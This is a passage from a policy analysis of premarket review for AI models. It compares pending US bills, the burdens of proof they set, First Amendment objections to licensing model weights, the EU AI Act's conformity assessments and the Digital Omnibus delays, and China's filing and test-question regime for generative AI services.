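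The July bill is narrower, but it has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. These three areas are central to the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, from which the sponsors had borrowed much of their June draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It is unclear whether the word "new" protects existing laws. California's training data law would probably survive, because it has little to do with catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws, and their attorneys general could sue under the federal act.

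The bill would also bar states from requiring certification or "other approval" related to catastrophic risk before a model is released. If Congress passed it, states could not set up their own premarket approval for frontier models, and there would be no federal approval requirement either.

On the day of Trahan's summary, Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of a Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The outline takes the opposite position on state law, and Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy,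 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. That could mean a check before release or only a duty to have the paperwork ready. The sponsors were still collecting comments on the bill's text.

### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar discussed a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI developers, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan, the senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would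 run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, a duty of care applies to the design of the model and not just to the paperwork around it. But it is vague, and its force would depend on whether victims or only the government could sue over a breach.

Anthropic circulated its own draft confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on October 16. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would need no license, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough"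 and promised to rewrite.

A developer has an interest in making the government prove its case to a judge. Anthropic also had a recent reason to want this, having lost two models to an order that no court had reviewed. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint goes further by requiring federal evaluation before release, but less far because the evaluator could not block anything (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

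### Who has to prove what, and what happens meanwhile

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, outlined a stricter plan on October 7. Federal experts would write the safety standards, and developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). This is close to a conformity assessment by an outside body. Requiring the audit before release makes passing it a condition of sale, so it differs little from an approval.

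| Design | Who must persuade whom | The model while the dispute lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | The developer must persuade the department | Off the market |
| Cantwell framework | The developer must satisfy an auditor | Off the market |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary must support the order at an internal hearing; in court, the developer must show that it was unlawful | Suspended, unless the judge intervenes |
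| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | The government decides and the company sues; the standard of proof is open | Probably blocked, as with most agency orders |
| Anthropic's draft | The government must persuade a court | Presumably available until the court rules |

These differences matter little when the evidence is clear. They decide the outcome when it is not, and with a new AI model it usually isn't. Suppose that a model has a probability p of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cause harm H, and blocking a safe one would cost the public a benefit B. Blocking is the better choice if

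p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + H)

If H is $10 billion and B is $500 million, the government should block the model whenever p is above 0.5 / 10.5, or about 5%. Ordinary civil courts require a probability above 50%. If the government had to prove danger to that standard, models with a 5% to 50% chance of being dangerous would stay on sale, even though the government should block them. Under a license, where the developer must prove safety, officials would tend to make the opposite mistake and refuse models with a 2% chance of being dangerous.

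Anthropic's test may be less demanding than that, because the government would have to prove that there is a risk of disaster, not that a disaster will happen. If a judge accepted that a 5% chance of catastrophe counts as an imminent catastrophic risk, the government would only have to show that the chance was 5%. The definition of the risk therefore matters about as much as the burden of proof, and the Senate negotiators had published neither.

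For open-weight models, a waiting period before release matters more than either audits or blocking orders. If a developer can publish the weights while a court considers the case, a ruling for the government will come too late to prevent the release. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, but only if officials know about the release beforehand. None of these blocking powers would work reliably on open models without advance notice, such as the 45 days in Warner's AI Safety Board bill.

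### Model weights and the First Amendment

Duffield of the Cato Institute objected that CAIP's model bill was a prior restraint. The same objection could apply to any law that requires permission to publish model weights. American courts presume that prior restraints on speech are unconstitutional. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in 1971, when it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Court has not decided whether publishing a model's weights is speech. The question arises mainly for open-weight models, since a company that sells access to a model on its own servers looks more like a service provider than a publisher.

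The argument that a permit is a prior restraint rests on court cases about computer code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and export rules required a license. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, because they gave officials wide discretion without prompt review by a court. The ruling never became settled law, since the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules. But another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. Researchers publish weights for similar reasons, so that others can study, criticize and build on a model, and on this view requiring a license to publish weights amounts to requiring one to publish research.

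The best reply is that the government would be regulating what the weights do. People download weights mostly to run the model, not to read the numbers for ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted the program's function. Rules that target function only have to serve an important public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary, and preventing engineered pandemics would surely count as such an interest.

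The reply is weaker if the danger is what a model tells people. An official who refuses a permit because a model explains how to make a pathogen is judging the content of its answers, and courts are much stricter about rules based on content. A model that breaks into computers by itself raises less of a problem, since hacking is conduct. The same law could therefore be constitutional when applied to hacking but doubtful when applied to pathogen instructions.

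Procedure may matter as much as the definition of speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film censorship because exhibitors had to go to court, with no assurance of a quick decision. It held that the censor must take the case to court and carry the burden of proof, and may hold up a film only briefly in the meantime. Anthropic's draft comes closest to meeting these conditions. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review would be open to challenge, and the Sanders bill would be the most vulnerable because it sets no deadline and puts the burden on the developer. However, the Court has since held that permits unrelated to content need not meet all of the *Freedman* conditions, so the outcome again depends on whether judges see the rule as regulating function or content.

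Review before release is most valuable for open weights, but the constitutional objection to it is also strongest there. Courts would probably uphold a narrow law with short deadlines and a real hearing before a judge, but would probably strike down a broad requirement that developers obtain a license to publish models, granted at an agency's discretion.

### Who backs which design

AI safety groups mostly preferred the FRONTIER Act to the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the override of state law and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill would let any member of the public, including an employee, report a safety incident confidentially, but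 the June draft would also have protected employees from retaliation.

In September a coalition that included ARI, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for the states to go further (ARI, 2026). The coalition did not ask for licensing. Many of the groups most worried about AI would apparently accept a system in which developers can release models without prior approval, if the standards were strict enough.

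The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, valued it partly because it would replace a patchwork of fifty state laws. Developers also want that patchwork replaced.

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23 and was still there in September. Like every other pending bill, it will expire on January 3, 2027. Democrats then take control of Congress, which should help the stricter designs. Cantwell would be in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, and Trahan sits on the House committee that would handle her revised bill. But a bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take a two-thirds majority in both chambers.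 Any law passed in 2027 will therefore need a good deal of Republican support. Republicans have backed audits, incident reports and emergency orders, but none has sponsored a bill in this Congress that requires an official's approval before release.

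## The European Parliament and the AI Act's check before market entry

Congress has passed none of its proposals, but the European Union has had an AI law in force since August 2024. The AI Act requires the makers of certain AI systems to show that the systems meet legal requirements before selling them, although in most cases the maker does the checking. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, had been asking for rules since 2017. It cannot propose a law itself, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to draft one, and it then negotiates the final text with the member states' governments.

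### What the Parliament asked for

The European Parliament made the earliest request in its February 2017 resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. Members wanted an EU-wide register of advanced robots, at least for some categories, and asked the Commission to consider setting up a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. Their definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", which would have excluded chatbots.

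The resolution mentions market approval only in providing that approval in one member state should be enough for the whole EU. An annex contains a "licence" for designers and another for users. Both are lists of good practice, such as building in kill switches, and no authority would have issued the licences or could have withdrawn them. One item does resemble prior permission, because designers should get a research ethics committee's endorsement before testing a robot under real conditions.

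Accounts of the vote differ. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), an official summary, gives 451 votes in favor and 138 against, with 20 abstentions. Deccan Chronicle's *Robots and artificial intelligence* gives 396 in favor and 123 against, with 85 abstentions. Excluding abstentions, about 76% voted in favor on either count. The Commission did not have to follow the recommendations, but it had to give reasons if it refused.

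In October 2020 the Parliament went much further, adopting three resolutions on the same day, on ethics, civil liability and intellectual property (*EP's Resolutions on Ethical Framework, Civil Liability and Intellectual Property Rights*). The ethics resolution covered software and algorithms as well as robots. It passed by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions (European Parliament, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, 2020).

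The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) included a draft law prepared by the Legal Affairs Committee. National authorities would have assessed high-risk AI and issued a "European certificate of ethical compliance" to systems that passed. This is the closest the Parliament has come to asking for premarket approval, because officials would have examined individual products. But the draft dealt with sensitive uses such as recruitment, and few legislators were thinking about general-purpose models in 2020.

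The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal kept the high-risk category but dropped the main feature of the 2020 draft by letting most makers assess their own systems.

### Article 28b and what survived of it

The Parliament voted on its amendments to the Act in June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release. They passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). One amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, added an Article 28b on foundation models. Foundation models are trained on broad data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks. The final Act calls them general-purpose AI models.

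Under Article 28b, a developer would have had to meet several requirements before putting a foundation model on the market, even under a free open-source license. It would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove. It would also have had to give the model appropriate levels of safety, interpretability and "corrigibility" (roughly, how readily people can correct it), and test for these with the help of independent experts.

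Under Article 28b, the developer would have judged for itself whether its model met these requirements, with no outside approval required, and kept its documentation available to national authorities for 10 years. The article also had no compute threshold, so a university that published a small language model would have had the same duties as OpenAI, although it could have met them with simpler measures.

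Negotiators for the Parliament and the governments kept about half of this and divided the models into two groups.

| Article 28b, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| The same duties for open-source models | Fewer duties for open-source models, unless they pose "systemic risk" |
| Every developer reduces a wide range of risks | Only developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks |
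| Independent experts help with evaluation | Testing is compulsory for models with systemic risk, but the Act does not require outsiders to take part |
| Every model goes into an EU database | Developers notify the Commission of models with systemic risk, and it publishes a list |
| A quality management system | No such duty for models |
| Design that saves energy | Documentation of energy use |
| A public summary of copyrighted training data | A public summary of all training content |

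The division into two groups helps small developers, but it also makes the strictest duties depend largely on a compute threshold, which can miss dangerous small models. The Parliament approved the final Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### A hiring tool on the way to market

The Act, officially *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, regulates most AI systems according to their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses if the maker, which the Act calls the provider, meets a set of requirements. For most other systems, it imposes only transparency duties or none.

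Suppose a 12-person company develops software that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. To put the product on the EU market after the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, the company will first have to take these steps.

1. It works out whether the software is high-risk. The Act lists eight areas, including education, policing and employment, and recruitment software is on the list. A listed system can escape if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as converting CVs into one format, but not if it profiles people. Ranking applicants by their likely performance is profiling, so the software is high-risk.
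2. It makes the software meet seven requirements, which cover risk management, data quality, documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The company might have to check whether the software ranks women lower than equally qualified men, and make it easy for a recruiter to overrule a ranking.
3. It writes a technical file, which describes the design, the training data, the test results and the arrangements for human oversight.
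4. It sets up a quality management system. This means written procedures for things like testing, handling data and reporting incidents, with a named person responsible for each.
5. It assesses itself. Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) reproduces the procedure, which has three parts. The company verifies its quality management system, compares the technical file with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the software, and will monitor it after sale, in the way that the file describes.
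6. It signs a declaration that the software conforms to the Act and adds the CE mark.
7. It enters itself and the software in a public EU database.

The company can then start selling the software without any official having read the file or tried the software. National authorities can later ask for the file and order the company to correct or withdraw the product. If the company substantially changes the software, it must repeat the assessment, unless it planned the changes and documented them in the original file.

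This check is a conformity assessment followed by registration. There is no queue, so an understaffed authority cannot delay the product. But a company whose software treats women unfairly has a strong reason to interpret its own test results generously. The signed declaration offers some protection because it makes the company responsible for the claim and gives investigators something to check. How much it deters companies will depend on how often the authorities investigate.

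The customers also have duties. A public authority must assess the software's effect on fundamental rights before using it. In 2023 the Parliament also wanted employers to consult workers' representatives and try to reach an agreement with them before using high-risk AI at work. The final Act only requires employers to inform them.

Many small companies would build a recruitment tool on someone else's model. The model's developer must agree in writing to supply the information and technical access that the small company needs to comply. This duty applies even to open-source general-purpose models, although other open-source components are exempt. It could matter a lot, because the company cannot describe how the model was trained without information from the developer. However, a developer could avoid this work by refusing to sell to recruitment companies.

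The hospital firm from the earlier examples would have fewer obligations, mostly about transparency, because drafting discharge letters is not on the high-risk list. If its software began to recommend treatments, it would probably count as a medical device, and the rules for devices could then make it high-risk. This new use would change the firm's obligations even if the model stayed the same.

### Biometric systems and the notified bodies

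Article 43 of the Act sets stricter rules for biometric systems than for hiring tools. Suppose another company sells face recognition to stadiums to spot banned fans. Its first four steps are the same, but it may not be allowed to assess itself. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 43*, the provider of a biometric system can choose between self-assessment and an outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. European standards organizations write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. If the standards do not exist yet, or if the company has followed only part of them, it must go to a notified body.

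A notified body is an organization, usually a private company, that a member state has designated to carry out outside assessments. It examines the quality management system and the technical file, can ask for access to the training data, and can run its own tests. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to four years. The company may not sell the product if the notified body refuses or while it is still deciding, and the Act sets no deadline for the decision.

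| Question | Hiring tool | Face recognition for stadiums |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses it? | The provider | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards |
| Can anyone refuse before sale? | No | Yes, if a notified body is involved |
| How long does the assessment remain valid? | Until a substantial modification | Up to four years if a notified body issued a certificate, or until a substantial modification |
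| Who pays? | The provider pays its own costs | The provider pays the notified body |

For the face recognition company, outside assessment works much like premarket approval, except that the assessor is usually a private body rather than an agency. The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, which creates the conflict of interest that Duflo and her colleagues found among pollution auditors in Gujarat. The Act limits this conflict by requiring notified bodies to tell each other about refusals, so a rejected company cannot hide its refusal when it applies to another one. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, a public authority does the assessment instead.

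The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other high-risk uses on the list, including hiring. The clause reproduced by Springlex (2024) requires it to consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Capacity could easily be the deciding factor. If 10 notified bodies could each assess 30 systems a year, and 1,200 hiring tools needed certificates, the first round would take four years. By then the earliest certificates would be expiring, and renewals would take up all 300 assessments available each year, leaving none for new products.

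Capacity was already a problem for the smaller number of systems that need outside assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, acknowledges that standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment arrangements. The law makes it easier to become a notified body. For example, an organization that already assesses medical devices or lifts can submit a single application under both the AI Act and the product law, where the product law allows it.

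Each applicant must also select the types of AI it wants to assess from a new list of codes. Three codes cover biometric systems, and others cover technologies such as generative AI and agents. This should stop an organization that specializes in image recognition from certifying an agent it does not understand, but it also reduces the number of organizations qualified to assess any one product.

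Organizations that assess other products may, under certain conditions, also check the AI inside them before being designated under the AI Act. According to the Omnibus's preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months from July 27, 2026, so it would end in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products start to apply. The binding article is more sensible, since it only requires these organizations to apply for designation by January 28, 2028. A court would normally follow the article, but the preamble may still worry assessors planning their work.

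### General-purpose models need notice, not permission

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply to a general-purpose model as such. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new one on the EU market has had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

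The Act presumes that a model has capabilities that pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because of its abilities or its number of users. The developer of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce systemic risks
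- to report serious incidents
- to protect the model against theft and tampering

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens over 60 days. Training takes 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 operations. At a steady pace, the model crosses the threshold on day 25, so the notice is due by day 39, three weeks before training ends. The notice is arguably due much earlier, because a developer that has reserved the chips for the whole run knows on the first day that the model will cross the threshold.

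The Commission therefore often learns about a model before it is finished, which would not happen under S. 5616. But the notice does not start a waiting period, so the developer can release the model on day 61 without hearing from the Commission. Warner's bills would make the developer wait 21 or 45 days after giving officials access. The developer can also argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the duties continue, and the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

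The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, comes a little closer to a review before release. Companies that sign it promise to release a model only if they themselves judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time the model goes on sale. Officials normally receive the report too late to study it before the release. Companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

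The rules place a much lighter burden on small firms that adapt a model than S. 2938 would. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. The hospital firm used 1/250,000 of that compute, so it would clearly be exempt, whereas it could not be sure of an exemption under S. 2938. The European test is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure what the change does, so someone could remove a model's safeguards with very little compute and stay far below the threshold.

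### What the Commission can do after release

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The developer must give the evaluators access, which can include the source code. The Commission can then ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

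For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. At S. 5616's maximum of $1 million a day, a fine would take well over a year to reach that amount. A percentage-based fine also grows with the company's turnover, so it is harder to treat as a routine business expense than a fixed fine.

These powers amount to a blocking order. The Commission has more freedom to use them than the Secretary of Commerce would have under the FRONTIER Act, because it may act where "necessary and appropriate", without having to find an imminent catastrophic risk. In practice it would probably discuss the problem with the developer first, and EU courts can review its decisions. The model can normally stay on sale in the meantime. Like the American blocking orders, these powers offer little protection against a dangerous open-weight model.

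The Act also mostly exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission may therefore have little power over a model that escapes while its developer is testing it. S. 2938 has a similar weakness, since it bans only release.

### How the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules

The duties for the hiring tool were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, because companies would otherwise have to comply before the standards were ready. The EU then moved the date for listed uses such as hiring and biometrics to December 2, 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original date for hiring tools.

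As a result, no company has yet had to complete the AI Act's high-risk procedure, so there is no direct evidence of how well it works. The delay is some evidence for Anderljung and colleagues' advice to have standards ready before licensing begins, because the EU set its deadline before the standards were ready and had to postpone it when they were late.

The delay also gives companies a reason to launch early. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can generally keep selling the same type afterwards without a conformity assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The company with the hiring tool could launch in November 2027 and avoid all seven steps. But if it redesigned the software in 2028 to detect unfair rankings better, it would have to go through the whole procedure. Launching early helps less with systems sold to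 public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Parliament's committees backed their version of the Omnibus by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, on March 18, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. The full Parliament adopted its position eight days later. The Commission wanted to stop requiring registration from companies that decide their system, though on the high-risk list, does only a minor task. An amendment in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) kept the requirement with a shorter form, because members considered registration crucial for public accountability.

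The Parliament largely got its way. Under the final law, these companies still have to register and state which exemption they are using, but they no longer have to summarize their reasons in the database. They must keep the full assessment for the authorities. An outsider can find a recruitment company that claims to be exempt and complain about it, but cannot easily judge whether the claim is right. The boundary is still uncertain, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission's classification guidelines were still in draft when the law was published.

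Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, and the committees approved it by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, as reported in Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026). The final vote on June 16 was less united, with 423 in favor, 57 against and 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks it down by political group:

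| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (center-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberals) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
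| Non-attached members | 9 | 14 | 5 |

Most of the abstentions came from the right, but unusually many French members also abstained. Of the 73 who voted, 57 abstained and only 7 supported the law. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus* that the French liberals and Socialists largely abstained, against the line of their own groups. The vote is weak evidence of members' views on checks before sale, because the package also banned "nudification" apps and set special rules for machinery.

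### Relief for smaller firms

The original Act gave small and medium-sized companies some help. The Omnibus adds new relief and extends some of that help to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets.

The 12-person company with the hiring tool could use a simplified form for its technical file, and notified bodies would have to accept that form from companies that need an outside assessment. It could also set up a simpler quality management system, an option the Act had previously limited to companies with fewer than 10 employees. Companies with partner or linked enterprises cannot use this second option, so a start-up could lose it if a large company bought a quarter of its shares. Some of the young firms that most need the simpler system may therefore be unable to use it.

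Small mid-caps gain most from a change to the fines. For most breaches, their fines used to be capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, and are now capped at whichever is lower. A company with 500 employees and a turnover of €100 million could previously be fined up to €15 million, and can now be fined at most €3 million. Small and medium-sized companies already had this protection. None of the American bills with a minimum daily fine has anything similar.

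The seven requirements stay the same, so the company still has to test its software for bias, keep logs and ensure effective human oversight. The Omnibus reduces its paperwork, which is a fixed compliance cost, but probably reduces the engineering work much less. Even the savings on paperwork depend on the Commission, which has to produce the short form and the guidelines for simpler quality management. The law sets no deadline for either, so they could arrive too late for companies preparing for December 2027.

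### Frontier models and prior approval

The Parliament did not ask for prior approval of frontier models in its resolutions of 2017 and 2020 or its amendments of 2023, and the Omnibus did not introduce it. The 2026 negotiations were mostly about making the existing rules easier to follow.

The Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office responsible for a small number of checks before sale. These cover high-risk systems that need an outside assessment and are either built by a company on its own general-purpose model or part of a very large online platform or search engine. In practice, these will mostly be biometric systems. The Commission must delegate the checks to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and the provider pays for them.

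If a leading AI company used its newest model to build a face recognition product, the AI Office could be responsible for having that product assessed before sale. The company could release the model itself, with all its other abilities, without approval.

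## China's filing requirement for generative AI: an approval regime in force

Chinese officials already review generative AI services before the public can use them. A total of 1,245 services had completed the procedure by October 31, 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Because Congress has enacted none of its licensing bills and the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, the Chinese procedure is the best available example of prior review applied to real chatbots. It is an imperfect guide for other countries because the examiners look mainly for politically unacceptable content.

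### From registration to approval

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. Organizations can develop and use generative AI without filing as long as they do not offer it to the public there. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size in private, and a bank can give its own staff a chatbot.

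Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials generally apply this phrase to every chatbot or image generator open to the public.

Article 17 does not require the provider to wait for an answer. It refers to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, under which companies file within 10 working days after starting a service. On paper, China requires only registration, but officials have made the requirement much stricter in practice. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based on interviews that the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise held with Chinese lawyers in 2024, describes a second filing procedure that the CAC had added for generative AI. Under this procedure, officials test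 the model and accept the filing only once they are satisfied.

Scholars had disagreed about whether the filing requirement amounted to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many firms only had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment saw something closer to licensing. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, but Zhang's description may still fit products that do not go through the second procedure.

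### How a filing proceeds

The lawyers told Bit Wise that the process was poorly formalized and kept changing. They did not even agree on whether the company or the CAC starts it. A typical filing goes roughly like this:

1. The company completes the older algorithm filing, which is largely a formality.
2. It prepares the documents for the generative AI filing. These include a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The self-assessment runs to more than 100 pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*.
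3. It applies to the provincial office of the CAC and sets up test accounts, so that officials can question the model before launch.
4. The national CAC reviews the filing too. Some provincial offices seem to run their own tests, while others may only forward the documents.
5. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times.
6. Once the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's name. Products that use the model must display the model's name and filing number.

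A company cannot formally fail the review; it keeps adjusting the model until officials accept it or the company gives up. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the review, so a company that hears nothing must keep its service off the market, as it would under the Sanders bill. Even after months of waiting, it has no refusal to challenge. Officials could create the same problem under S. 2938 by repeatedly asking for more information.

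If a company launches without filing, the authorities can order it to correct this and then suspend the service. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that the CAC may take unfiled services down, particularly if they have many users or generate illegal content. A small unfiled service that generates no illegal content may therefore stay online for some time.

### Test questions and pass rates

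SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, reported that a technical document published in March 2024, TC260-003, set out what the security assessment should cover. A national standard followed on November 1, 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax among its drafters, so some of the companies that have to pass the assessment helped write the standard.

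The standard lists 31 kinds of risk and requires companies to build their own banks of test questions. The pass marks given below for refusals come from Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy.

| What the company tests | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 questions | At least 90% of sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | It refuses at least 95% of a sample of 300 |
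| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | It refuses at most 5% of a sample of 300 |
| Blocked keywords | 10,000 words | None, but the company updates the list every week |

To pass, a model must refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions. But a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive, because the questions it should answer cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way, which is harder to train than refusal.

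Companies seem to prepare far more test questions than the minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the regulator required 20,000 to 70,000 questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer.

### Political control and safety in one test

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", including subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

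The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks, which cover core values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums total 850 and 280 questions, respectively. According to the Wall Street Journal report, roughly half of the questions that models had to refuse concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

None of the 31 risks expressly covers help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. A company could test for help with weapons under the heading of terrorism, but the 90% pass mark would be badly suited to it. If 20 of the 2,000 questions dealt with pathogens, a model could answer all 20 dangerously and still score 99%. The pass mark makes some sense for rude or biased answers, where one bad answer does limited harm.

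ChinaTalk found that the CAC rarely emphasizes weapons or misaligned AI, and that poor results by leading Chinese companies on benchmarks for these risks have drawn little response. The LessWrong post *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* complains that DeepSeek published the weights of its v3.2 model without any documented safety testing. DeepSeek was in the registry by then, though publishing weights is arguably outside the Interim Measures, which regulate services.

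The political part of the review appears to work. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots followed Beijing's official line in tests, even when the test accounts were set to New York. Officials who know what they want from a model can evidently get it by withholding permission. Other governments can learn little from this about whether examiners could recognize a dangerous ability, which is much harder than recognizing a forbidden opinion.

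### A shorter route for applications

Many companies build products on someone else's model. If the product directly calls a model that has already completed filing, the company needs only a registration.

| | Filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A company offers a chatbot based on a model it developed or fine-tuned | A company builds an app on a filed model without changing it |
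| Who reviews it | Provincial and national offices | The provincial office only |
| Documents | The full set | A simplified set that relies on the model's filing |
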